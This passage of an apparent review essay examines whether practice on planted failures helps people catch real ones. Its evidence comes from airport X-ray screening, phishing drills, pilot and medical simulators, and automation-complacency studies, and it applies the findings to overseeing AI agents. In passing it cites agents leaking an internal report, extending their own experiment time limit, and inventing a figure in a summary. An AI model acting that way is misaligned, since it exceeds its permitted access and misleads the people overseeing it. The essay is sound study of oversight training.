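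The same airport also ran covert tests, sending people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of almost 1,200 tests, a lower share than for projected threats. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that catching projected threats and catching real ones take much the same ability. It is not evidence that projection improves that ability, because screeners who were already better would do better on both even if projection taught them nothing.

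The airport's records also lack a usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid or a laptop left inside, and the system counts these rejections together with the mistaken ones. Nobody can therefore calculate from these data how much of the four-year rise came from greater sensitivity and how much from a greater readiness to reject bags.

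Buser and colleagues also point to a possible side effect. A screener who has only ever seen projected threats may think a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection, even though this means the suspicious object is really in the bag. The covert tests help because they keep screeners expecting that a threat may be real.

Planted cases also need to be worth the effort compared with adding a second checker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated breast-cancer screening, inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images.

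### What months of X-ray practice can do

Screeners also train on computers away from the checkpoint, and the evidence that this teaches them to detect threats is much stronger. Two experiments at mid-sized European airports followed 372 screeners who practised for about 20 minutes a week. At each airport, one group used an adaptive program that started with threats shown from an easy angle in fairly empty bags. As a screener improved, the program rotated the threats, covered them with other objects and filled the bags. After each image, the screener saw whether their answer was right and where any threat was. The other group used a conventional program with a smaller library and fixed combinations of threats and bags.

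All the screeners took the same test before the training, after three months and after six. The test showed 128 bags, each once with a threat and once without, so it measured both hits and false alarms. The threats came in pairs with similar shapes, and the adaptive program's library contained only one of each pair. The table gives the improvement in sensitivity after three months, in standard deviations.

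| Airport and program | Threats in the adaptive program's library | Similar threats held back |
|---|---|---|
| First airport, adaptive | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| First airport, conventional | about 0 | about 0 |
| Second airport, adaptive | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Second airport, conventional | 0.24 | 0.32 |

These gains are large, and greater suspicion cannot explain them because the measure is sensitivity. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement carried over to threats the screeners had not practised on. This is among the clearest workplace evidence that practice with artificial threats can make people better at telling threats from harmless cases.

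The gains differed considerably by type of threat. Before training, screeners detected homemade bombs much less well than guns. After six months with the adaptive program, they detected bombs as well as guns or slightly better. Screeners already know guns, which have a typical shape and turn up at checkpoints as toys, but hardly any of them ever see a bomb at work. So practice helped most with the threat they had seen least on the job. Detection of knives improved least, and after six months they were the hardest type to detect. The researchers suggest this is because knives are small and have few distinctive features. At the first airport, three months of practice made no clear difference to how well screeners detected even the knives in the library.

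All the bombs in the test had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source. Someone who has learned to look for those five parts will recognise many bombs, but perhaps not one that works without some of them. The researchers accept that the threats they held back from training may have looked so much like the trained ones that screeners recognised familiar shapes and learned nothing more general. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues reported in 2005 that detection fell sharply when they replaced the objects people had trained on with new ones from the same categories.

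In the airport experiments, training therefore helped screeners spot new examples of the kinds of threat they had practised on, but only when the new examples looked like the practised ones. This is the second degree on the scale of transfer set out at the beginning. The experiments did not test screeners on kinds of threat absent from their training. The screeners also knew they were being tested, and half of the images contained a threat, so the gains may be smaller on a shift in which nearly every bag is harmless.

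### Learning the marks of the fake

A planted threat can look fake. For example, a projected bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or float at an angle above a laptop that lies flat. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate projected images for such artefacts. Based on the ratings, 24% of images had artefacts, 26% had unrealistic scenarios, and 34% had at least one of these problems. Most problems occurred with trays of loose items such as shoes and jackets, where 65% of images had a problem, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

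This technical fault could affect what people learn. A screener who gets credit for catching each projected threat has good reason to use any clue that works. An odd angle can help them spot a projected bomb, but not a real one that somebody has packed carefully. Practice would then teach screeners to recognize fakes, and their scores would rise without their getting any better at catching real threats.

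*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether artefacts help screeners. It gave 83 professional screeners a simulated task with 600 projected images from a real airport. Each image appeared with the threat for some screeners and without it for others. Threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to the objects around them, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. This is probably because people notice an odd angle before they know what the object is, but can see that a bomb passes through a shoe only after they have noticed the bomb.

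The effect was small. About one image in six had an alignment problem, and the researchers estimate that without such problems the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. They conclude that screeners look mainly for threats rather than artefacts. This is convincing up to a point, since people who relied on odd angles alone could not have caught 88% of the projections.

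The choice of bags made a much bigger difference than obvious visual flaws. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of simple, uncluttered bags. Random projection often puts a threat in an easy bag, while a smuggler would choose a difficult one, so the worry about fakes is justified. Planted threats can also be too easy to spot because nobody has tried to hide them, or because people have seen the same ones before.

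Invented AI failures can also be too easy to spot. A command that wipes a database in the middle of a routine task stands out much as a floating bomb does, but an upload that follows naturally from what the agent was doing, as in the case of the leaked report, does not.

### Learning what normal looks like

Threats are varied and hard to predict, but harmless bags contain much the same things every day. Trainees could instead learn the harmless items so well that anything else stands out. This training would avoid the problem of fakes because it would use none.

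In an experiment with 60 novices, one group learned to sort X-ray images of single threats into 14 categories, such as grenades or small firearms. Another group sorted only permitted items, and a third divided the same number of practice images equally between threats and permitted items. Everyone then judged 168 bags with six items in each. Half the bags contained a threat, and none of these threats had appeared in anyone's training.

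| Items in training | Sensitivity (d') | Threats caught | Safe bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 1.00 | about 75% | about 37% |
| Permitted items only | 1.46 | about 62% | about 13% |
| Both | 1.45 | about 70% | about 18% |

The last two columns are estimates based on each group's average sensitivity and criterion. They show why a single score would be misleading. People who had studied only permitted items were much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, yet they caught fewer threats because they had become readier to call a bag safe. If they had stopped as many safe bags as the threats-only group, they would have caught about 87% of the threats. The group that studied both had the most useful result in practice, with about half as many false alarms as the threats-only group and a hit rate that was not statistically different.

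The people who trained only on permitted items saw none of the test's kinds of threat during training. The experiment is therefore a rare example of people getting better at detecting kinds of target they had not practised finding, although they surely knew from ordinary life what a gun or a knife is. Their gain also did not depend on having seen the particular harmless items before. In bags with at most one permitted item from the training, sensitivity was 1.34 for this group and 0.81 for the group that had studied threats.

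The experiment was short and tested people immediately after training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Threats were common and the bags were simple. In a follow-up experiment with more overlapping objects, people detected fewer threats, and the benefits of learning the permitted items were clearest when objects overlapped little. Offering some participants in the follow-up more money for better answers made no measurable difference.

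The method suits AI oversight in one respect, because overseers see plenty of real examples of normal output every day. It should help them notice when an agent does something visibly unusual, such as editing the time limit on its own experiment. It should help less when each step looks normal and only the combination is harmful. To stop the leaked report, an overseer would have to know enough about the company's affairs to recognize that the report does not belong on a public site, and knowing how uploads usually look would not be enough.

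### What phishing drills achieve

A good phishing email is harmful in this way because it looks like an ordinary message about holidays or a parking ticket. Many organisations try to prepare staff with embedded training. They occasionally send a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives advice. The idea is attractive because people get the lesson just when they have shown they need it.

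Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training in a randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Each employee received one of ten fake phishing emails in each of eight months during 2023. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of five groups for the whole trial. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw a training page. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and it either gave general tips or discussed the email the employee had fallen for.

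On average, the trained groups clicked on about 17 fewer emails per 1,000 than the control group (1.7 percentage points). With almost 20,000 people in the trial, this difference is too large to attribute to chance. But it is tiny compared with the differences in click rates between the emails, as four of them show.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
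|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training had its largest relative effect on an email that hardly anyone fell for, and almost no effect on the one that fooled the most people. Avoiding one email also didn't reliably predict avoiding the next. Under 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

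The variation between emails also makes it easy for an organisation to believe its training worked when it didn't. If it sends the holiday email in January and the login email in June, the click rate will fall from about 30% to about 2% even if nobody has learned anything. To tell whether the training made a difference, the organisation needs a control group that gets the same emails at the same time. It could make the same mistake with AI exercises if it ran a hard one in spring and an easier one in autumn.

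The 1.7-point average understates the effect on people who saw a training page, because it includes those who never clicked and so never saw one. But few of those who saw one paid it much attention. People closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on its type. More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and people completed the training in only 24% of cases. Ho and colleagues found no sign of training fatigue, since completion was just as low the first time people saw a page as on later occasions.

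Among people assigned to interactive training, those who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than those who had not. This is the most encouraging figure in the trial but also the least certain, because the organisation assigned the training at random but employees chose whether to finish it. People who finish are probably more careful with their email anyway.

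Ho and colleagues reply that people who completed the plain pages did not do better afterwards, although they too had chosen to finish. This is some evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped, but it is not conclusive. Completing a plain page only required clicking a button at the bottom, while the interactive exercise required an answer to every question, so the people who finished it may well have been more conscientious. To find out, researchers would have to assign some employees at random to finish the exercise and see whether they improve as much as the volunteers did.

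The trial counted clicks on fake emails but not mistakes with genuine ones, so it has no false-alarm rate. People may have learned to recognise phishing a little better or become slightly more wary of links in general. Wariness is a plausible explanation because a later study by Lain and colleagues found that embedded training helped employees slightly, but no more than just emailing them a warning about the consequences of failing again.

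### Better results elsewhere, and how fast they fade

Earlier studies, which Ho and colleagues review, were more favourable to phishing training. The best field evidence for training comes from Siadati and colleagues, who analysed eight months of drills at a company with 19,000 employees. Each employee received a random selection from 26 fake emails, so the study did not mistake a run of easier emails for learning. They concluded that training improved people's ability to recognise persuasive attacks. However, they had no randomised control group and estimated the effect with a statistical model, which cannot rule out other differences between people who had and had not received training. Other field studies found that clicks fell over time, but they lacked a proper control group, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot, as in the example of the January and June emails.

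Randomised trials have had less favourable results. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees over three rounds of fake emails. In a larger study by Lain and colleagues, which followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, those who received embedded training clicked more often than those who did not. Together with the San Diego result, these trials suggest that training as organisations usually deliver it has an effect near zero, perhaps slightly positive. Volunteers in laboratory studies did get better at recognising phishing after spending several minutes or more on the material, so the trials don't show that people cannot learn to do it.

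Even when people learn something, they seem to lose it quickly. In several studies that Ho and colleagues cite, employees or students scored better on security quizzes right after training, but four to five months later they scored no better than they had before. In one study, the benefit of a single session was gone after a month.

All employees in the San Diego trial also had to take a yearly general course on computer security that covered phishing at length. They took it at different times, so on any given day some had finished it the week before and others many months earlier. If the course protected people for a few months, recent participants should have clicked less, but people who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had completed it more than a year before. Either the benefit disappears within weeks, or people don't apply what they learn for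 a quiz when they read their email. The second possibility resembles what happened with the general's story, which readers remembered but did not think of when they needed it.

### Why X-ray practice looks so much better

Part of the explanation is attention. An X-ray screener's only task is to search the image, and screeners usually change position after about 20 minutes. An employee reading email is trying to get through the day's work, and judging whether a message is genuine is at most a small part of that. A developer who approves an agent's commands is in much the same situation. A professional reviewer with no other task might get more from the same training.

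The adaptive X-ray program also tells screeners whether they were right about every image, harmless or not, so they learn from false alarms as well as misses. In a phishing drill, only people who click get feedback. Those who delete the fake email never find out that they were right, and anyone who deletes a genuine message as suspicious may never learn of the mistake. These drills can teach people that they are too trusting, but give them very little help telling fake messages from genuine ones.

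The X-ray course also gave people far more practice than the phishing trial. At 150 to 300 images a session, six months of weekly training comes to about 4,000 to 8,000 images. The phishing trial sent each person eight emails. The nearly 16,000 people in its four training groups saw about 15,300 training pages in eight months, or roughly one each, and many closed the page at once. An afternoon of red teaming holds people's attention far better than an unrequested web page, but the number of examples it gives them is probably much closer to the phishing trial's than to the X-ray course's.

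The comparison is not quite fair to phishing drills, because the screeners took an announced test full of threats, while the office workers faced unannounced tests in their own inboxes on ordinary days. Phishing training also looks good in laboratory tests with volunteers. X-ray training might look less impressive if researchers randomly gave some screeners months of practice and others none, then sent real prohibited items past both groups during normal shifts. The airport's covert tests come close to this, but they compared screeners with higher and lower scores, not screeners with and without training.

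## Do simulated emergencies prepare crews for ones they have not practised?

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in flight simulators throughout their careers. An X-ray screener only has to spot a threat, but a flight crew must also work out what has failed and keep the aircraft flying. Researchers can test these abilities in a simulator by changing when and how a familiar failure appears.

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well trained pilots handle emergencies presented in unfamiliar ways, in a study published in 2013. Eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator of their aircraft. When the emergencies matched the ones in their training, all 18 responded correctly every time. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical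 errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Geven blamed the usual drills, which give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) add that the pilots in Casner's study took longer to respond to unexpected events. To isolate the effect of surprise, they gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. In one test, the pilots knew the stall would come at a certain landmark. In the other, they thought they were in a study of sensory illusions, and the stall began just as they looked away from their instruments to rate how sick they felt. Although all of them had practised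 stall recovery earlier in the session, they had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them.

*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, a study in a Boeing 737 simulator belonging to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had a similar result. Fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots who met a surprise stall strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing. The study did not test the same stall on pilots who had been warned of it, so surprise may not fully explain the poor result.

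Crews have had the same trouble in real flights. In 2009, ice on the sensors of Air France flight 447 cut off its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The crew could not make sense of the situation, the aircraft stalled, and it crashed less than four and a half minutes after the first sign of a problem. Clewley and Nixon (2019), in *Understanding Pilot Response to Flight Safety Events Using Categorisation Theory*, note that at least 13 earlier crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way. Four of them did not recognise what had happened, two mistook it for a different fault, and none connected it with the correct procedure. In their explanation, people recognise an event by its likeness to a typical case or one they remember, and an unusual fault may resemble neither.

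### What varied practice changed

In 2018, Dutch researchers published an experiment on whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot spent about half an hour flying 14 practice runs with a failed engine or rudder.

Ten of the pilots had fixed practice. They knew beforehand which failure was coming and how to respond, and they repeated each type of run several times before moving on to the next. The other ten had varied practice, in which the two types of failure came in mixed order and the timing, the wind and the affected side of the aircraft changed. These pilots knew beforehand only that something would go wrong, and they learned what it was and how to deal with it after their first attempt in each pair of runs.

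Everyone then flew two surprise tests. The more important one took place at an airport they had not used in practice. During take-off, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with both failures, but never together and never through to a landing.

The practice had illustrated the principle that made the landing dangerous. When one engine is weak, the stronger one makes the aircraft turn and roll to one side. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces on the wings and tail, but these work only if air flows over them fast enough. Below about 80 knots, they cannot overcome the pull of the stronger engine at high power. A pilot who slows down to land and then adds power, normally a sensible correction, can therefore lose control. It is safer to land fast, or to descend steeply with little power.

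In the other test, which the pilots flew first, the only fault was an airspeed indicator that falsely showed the aircraft slowing down. This fault did not involve uneven engine power, so the principle from the practice session did not help.

| Result | Varied practice | Fixed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway after the engine and rudder failures | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
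| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds (9 pilots) | 21 seconds (8 pilots) |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 11 seconds (5 pilots) | 24 seconds (7 pilots) |
| Average time to name the false airspeed reading | 118 seconds (9 pilots) | 136 seconds (9 pilots) |

Landings differed markedly between the two groups. Four of the ten pilots with fixed practice lost control in the air, and three of the ten responded by adding power, which made the loss of control worse. The pilots with varied practice also rated the events as easier to understand.

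However, none of the differences in how quickly the groups named the failures was statistically significant. The large gap for the rudder failure compares only the pilots who named it, and half of the varied group never did. Afterwards, all 20 pilots said they had noticed that the aircraft was becoming hard to control. Varied practice therefore helped them understand and handle a problem they could already feel, but did not make them faster at detecting it.

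When the airspeed reading was false, the groups did not differ on any measure, including how surprised the pilots were and how well they thought they understood the problem. The test had so few pilots that it could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign that varied practice made them better at finding faults in general.

The experiment also had only ten pilots in each group, so the true advantage in landings could be much smaller than 9 against 2 suggests. The pilots were tested in the same simulator they had practised in (a quasi-transfer test), on the same day, and were not tested again later. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA, concluded that the state of the research did not yet allow a formal meta-analysis, so there is no pooled estimate to show whether the Dutch result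 is typical.

### The model that practice builds

The Dutch researchers attribute this to varied practice forcing trainees to work out what is happening. Pilots who know only that something will fail have to check the instruments, feel how the aircraft responds and test a guess, whereas pilots told that the right engine will fail and that they should continue the take-off only have to carry out the response.

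If the failure always occurs on the same side in the same wind, a pilot may learn a set of movements that suits only that case. Varying the side and the wind lets the pilot see what stays the same, which in this experiment was the relation between uneven power, speed and control. Mixing the failures also keeps pilots from assuming that the last solution will work again. They develop a model of how the aircraft behaves, which they can use to predict what will happen in a landing they have never practised. People who compared two stories with the same solution seem to have gained a similar understanding, since they could then solve the tumour puzzle without a hint.

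The explanation fits the results, particularly the better use of engine power, but the experiment did not test it separately. The varied group had less information beforehand, a mixed order of failures and harder flying conditions, and any of these could have caused the difference. Three of its pilots also briefly lost control during practice, so they had experienced the danger directly. The group's advantage in landings remained significant when those three were excluded.

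A model like this stops helping when a failure has a different cause. Understanding uneven engine power does not help a pilot recognise a faulty airspeed indicator. The same limit would probably apply to someone who oversees a coding agent. A developer who has practised with many different cases of an agent working around an obstacle might be ready for the agent that offered to publish an internal report after an upload failed, and for the research system that tried to extend its own time limit. Both systems were trying to get around an obstacle. The same practice would help little with an invented figure in a summary, because nothing had blocked the agent.

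The failures also differ in how they appear. The pilots were expecting malfunctions, had been told to report any problem as soon as they noticed it, and could feel the aircraft pulling to one side. An overseer may have no comparable cue when an agent is about to leak a report. Even an excellent understanding of how agents behave doesn't help until the overseer has a reason to use it.

### When practice makes people worse

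Training can also make people perform worse in another setting, which is called negative transfer. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) gives the example of American Airlines flight 587, which hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead of it soon after leaving New York in November 2001. The pilot moved the rudder so hard in both directions that the strain tore it off, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators named the design of the rudder system and the airline's training programme as contributing factors. An unrealistic simulator exercise could have taught the pilot to respond to such turbulence with aggressive movements.

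One accident is not enough to prove that the exercise was to blame, and experiments on negative transfer are scarce. Pennings and her colleagues found only about a dozen fairly recent studies, most of them done in laboratories, so they interviewed ten training experts about their concerns. Experiments for the FAA later tested some of these concerns.

One worry was that trainers might vary practice too little or too much. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) had 76 volunteers play a computer game in which they disarmed three types of mine, each by pressing a different sequence of keys. One group practised a single type per session, another practised all three in mixed order from the start, and a third practised the types separately before mixing them.

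When the test mixed all three types, people who had practised one type at a time made more mistakes on the first key. They knew the sequences but had never had to choose between them. When a new type of mine appeared, people who had practised in mixed order from the start made the most errors, significantly more than those who had practised one type at a time. The researchers suggest that the mixed-order group had concentrated on choosing a sequence and learned less about how the signals on the screen related to the keys.

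This second result suggests that more variety is not always better, but the evidence is weak. A decoy mine in the practice sessions happened to prepare the one-at-a-time group well for the new type. The difference was barely statistically significant, and all the differences between groups had disappeared a week later, perhaps partly because the first test gave everyone some practice of both kinds. The group that moved gradually from separate to mixed practice did not clearly do better than the others. The experiment therefore does not show how much variety an exercise should have.

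Another worry was that pilots who deliberately fly past warnings to practise stalls might get used to ignoring alarms and react slowly to a real one. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half flew the simulated aircraft into each stall, past a series of warnings, and then recovered. The rest started from a simulation paused at the moment when they had to act. In a later surprise stall, the two groups reacted equally fast, so the experiment did not confirm the worry.

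The same study also tested whether the pilots could recognise a stall. They judged six situations, only two of which were stalls. The others included false stall warnings and the shaking that occurs when an aircraft flies too fast, so pilots could not do well by calling everything a stall. Pilots who had flown into the stalls did somewhat better, although the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups differed most clearly on the high-speed shaking, which four of the 20 pilots in the paused group and none in the other group mistook for a stall.

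If this result is correct, watching a failure develop helps people learn what it looks like, including how to tell it from a harmless or different event. But the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two apparent differences could easily be due to chance. The practice also had a possible drawback. Pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves had practised at their own pace, which the surprise stall did not allow. Landman, Mol and colleagues report in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises* that these pilots felt under much more time pressure in the surprise stall than in the first test. Their average rating rose from 47 to 66 out of 100, while the other group's hardly changed.

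In a third experiment, reported in *Simulator study into the effects of overruled pilot decision making*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) had an instructor tell 19 of 38 commercial pilots to disregard a correct decision so that the lesson could continue. In one scenario, the pilots received a warning to pull up because they were too close to a mountain. The instructor said that they should normally obey it but could carry on this time. When the same warning later came unexpectedly, the researchers found no significant difference between these pilots and the others. But six of the 19 said that the earlier instruction had made them confused or hesitant, and two of them responded substantially late.

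Facilitators of AI exercises may face the same temptation. If a participant wants to stop the agent in the first five minutes, the rest of the scenario cannot happen, and the easiest solution is to tell them to approve the action anyway. The pilot experiment gives only weak evidence that this does harm, but a facilitator can avoid the risk by praising the decision to stop and starting a new scenario.

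### Practising under stress

Sometimes people know what to do but cannot think clearly enough to do it. To address this, stress-exposure training first teaches trainees how stress affects them. They then practise ways of coping with it, and finally perform their tasks under increasing pressure.

Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?*, tested whether the benefit of stress training carries over to new circumstances. After training, some people faced a different source of stress and others had to do a different task. The benefit carried over in both cases. This is broader transfer than in most of the pilot studies, which makes sense because techniques for staying calm do not depend on knowing how a particular machine works. The experiment is good evidence that training can help people perform under new kinds of pressure, but the participants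 knew what task they had to do, so it did not test whether they would notice an unannounced failure.

Training for sudden shocks has had similar success in aviation. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect*, tested 40 two-pilot airline crews. Half the crews received a briefing and simulator practice on handling startling events, including which settings of pitch, power and bank would keep the aircraft stable. Each crew then flew one of two emergencies that differed from the practice. In one, the airspeed and altitude data failed at high altitude and an engine fire bell rang. In the other, a crew short of fuel unexpectedly had to abandon a landing.

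The trained crews flew significantly better than the untrained ones. The untrained crews had no other practice, so part of the benefit may have come from extra time in the simulator. The briefing also gave the trained crews settings they could use in almost any emergency. That makes the training useful, because a crew that can keep the aircraft stable has time to find out what is wrong. In the high-altitude emergency, how well a crew diagnosed the problem also helped predict how well it performed.

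For an AI overseer, the equivalent would be a safe first move that works before anyone understands the failure, such as pausing the agent and withdrawing its access. People could practise this in any invented incident and use it in a very different real one. However, learning to stay calm does not help with boredom, which is more likely than stress in an overseer on the sixtieth permission prompt of the day. Stress and startle usually begin when someone realises that something is wrong.

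### From simulated patients to real ones

Researchers cannot cause engine failures on passenger flights to test training, so evidence from real flying is often what pilots report. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said that training helped them recognise when they had lost their sense of which way was up. They may be right, but they cannot report the times they did not notice. The evidence from medicine is better because some dangerous events happen often enough for researchers to observe how trained staff treat real patients.

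*Simulation-based Training Improves Physicians' Performance in Patient Care* (Bruppacher, Alam and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of 20 trainee anaesthetists who had to take heart-surgery patients off the machine that pumps their blood during the operation. The researchers randomly assigned half to practise in a simulator and half to discuss the procedure in a seminar. Experts rated the doctors' work with real patients without knowing which training each had received. The simulator group did better two weeks after training and was still ahead at five weeks.

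The seminar group also received training, so having had a lesson cannot by itself explain the advantage. Despite the small groups, this is strong evidence that simulator practice can change what people do at work. But the doctors were performing a planned procedure they had specifically practised, so this is near transfer, and nobody had to detect an unexpected failure.

Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training*, studied an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head has emerged. An English hospital required all its maternity staff to practise the response on a mannequin. Staff used the recommended first manoeuvre, which changes the position of the mother's legs, in 29% of such births before the training and 87% afterwards. The share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study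 had no control group, so other improvements in care may have contributed, but such a large change in the use of a manoeuvre that staff had practised is hard to explain without the training. Staff recorded the emergency in about 2% of births both before and after, so the improvement was in how they responded once they recognised the problem, and there is no sign that they recognised it more often.

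A randomised trial offers less support for broader benefits. In *Simulation-based Team Training for Multi-professional Obstetric Care Teams* (2017), Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to either a day of team training with simulated emergencies or no such training. Over the following year, the trained units had no fewer serious complications overall, but they had about half the odds of injuring a baby whose shoulder was stuck, an emergency with a definite sequence of manoeuvres to learn.

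## Does seeing a machine fail in training help its operator catch later failures?

The pilots and doctors in these simulators practised on failing engines and sick patients. An AI overseer has an additional problem, because the system that fails is often the one the overseer relies on for help. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the early 1990s in simulated control rooms, where an operator supervises an automated process that works nearly all the time. Some tested whether showing operators the machine's failures in training, much as an AI exercise does, helps them catch more of its later failures.

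In this research, complacency means checking an automated system less than one should, so that its failures are missed. A developer whose coding agent has behaved well for a month would be complacent if they approved its commands after reading only the first few words. Nothing goes wrong as long as the agent is right, so the developer has no reason to notice the habit.

Complacency can lead to both kinds of error that automated aids cause, omission and commission. A developer who has come to rely on an automated checker makes an omission error by letting an internal report be uploaded because the checker did not flag it. A developer makes a commission error by removing an outdated library that the agent blames for a crash, even though the error log shows a different cause.

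### A spacecraft that mostly runs itself

At the Berlin Institute of Technology, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues studied both errors with a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions in the cabin within a target range. Now and then something breaks. A valve may leak or get stuck, for example, or a sensor may fail. An automated aid then helps the operator in three steps:

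1. It raises an alarm, which the operator confirms with a click.
2. It displays a diagnosis and a list of suitable actions.
3. The operator controls the affected subsystem by hand and sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

Operators can also find faults without the aid, by looking at tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can record everything an operator looks at. Operators also have to write down one value every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times, so careful checking competes with other work, as it does in most jobs.

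The aid can invite an omission error by staying silent when there is a fault, or a commission error by naming the wrong one.

### A warning compared with experience

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether seeing a diagnostic aid fail prepares people better than hearing that it might. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. On the first day, all the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, the researchers taught them all to use the aid, warned them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

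Half the students got only this warning and trained with an aid that handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss two faults |
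|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups differed greatly at the first fault the aid missed. Those who had seen the aid stay silent in training kept looking at the readings when no alarm was on, and most of them found the fault. The warning alone left most people unprepared, though the experiment had no unwarned group to test whether it helped at all.

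Seeing failures in training gave the experienced group a better chance of catching the first fault the machine missed, but by the second, the warned group had almost caught up. The experienced group did as well as before, which suggests that the second fault was not simply easier. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the experienced group had learned from two in training.

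An organisation could let people learn on the job if the first failure only wastes a few minutes, but practice beforehand is much better if that failure deletes a customer's database. People also learn from a real failure only if they find out about it. In the simulation, an overlooked fault pushes some reading far out of range, so the operator will probably notice it eventually. A leaked report may leave no such sign, and then an exercise may be the only place where people see what they missed.

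The improvement is also hard to classify as either skill or suspicion. Bahner and colleagues did not report how often people declared a fault when there was none, so we can't calculate sensitivity (d'). But whether or not the experienced students needed less evidence to raise an alarm, they collected about a third more of it, and in this task the readings generally allow an operator to tell whether something is broken. Distrust that leads people to check more can make them better at telling failures from normal cases, though it takes more effort. This works only if an overseer has something informative to check. Developers can check where an upload is going, but more checking won't help much if all they have is the agent's own account of what it did.

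The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people in the warned group failing to catch it, against 2 of 11 in the other group. This leaves out two of the 23 participants without explanation, but it probably doesn't matter much. Even if both were in the warned group and caught the fault, 8 of 12 people in that group would have failed to catch it, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction only about once in 40 times.

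The more troubling gap is that the paper describes no feedback for the warned group. The researchers had the experienced group record every fault in training and told them how many they had found, to make sure they noticed the aid's failures. If the warned group got no feedback, some of the experienced group's advantage may have come from the feedback, which also helped observers in Mackworth's watch-keeping experiments. An AI exercise that shows people failures but never tells them which ones they missed might therefore do less good.

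### The benefit stayed with the practised failure

Students who had seen the aid miss faults were no better at catching its wrong diagnosis. The two groups checked diagnoses equally thoroughly, and about three-quarters of the students in each followed the wrong one. The wrong diagnosis was a kind of failure that the training had not included, tested in the same system on the same day. On the scale of transfer set out at the beginning, the training helped the experienced students with the kind of failure they had practised, but not with a new kind in the same system.

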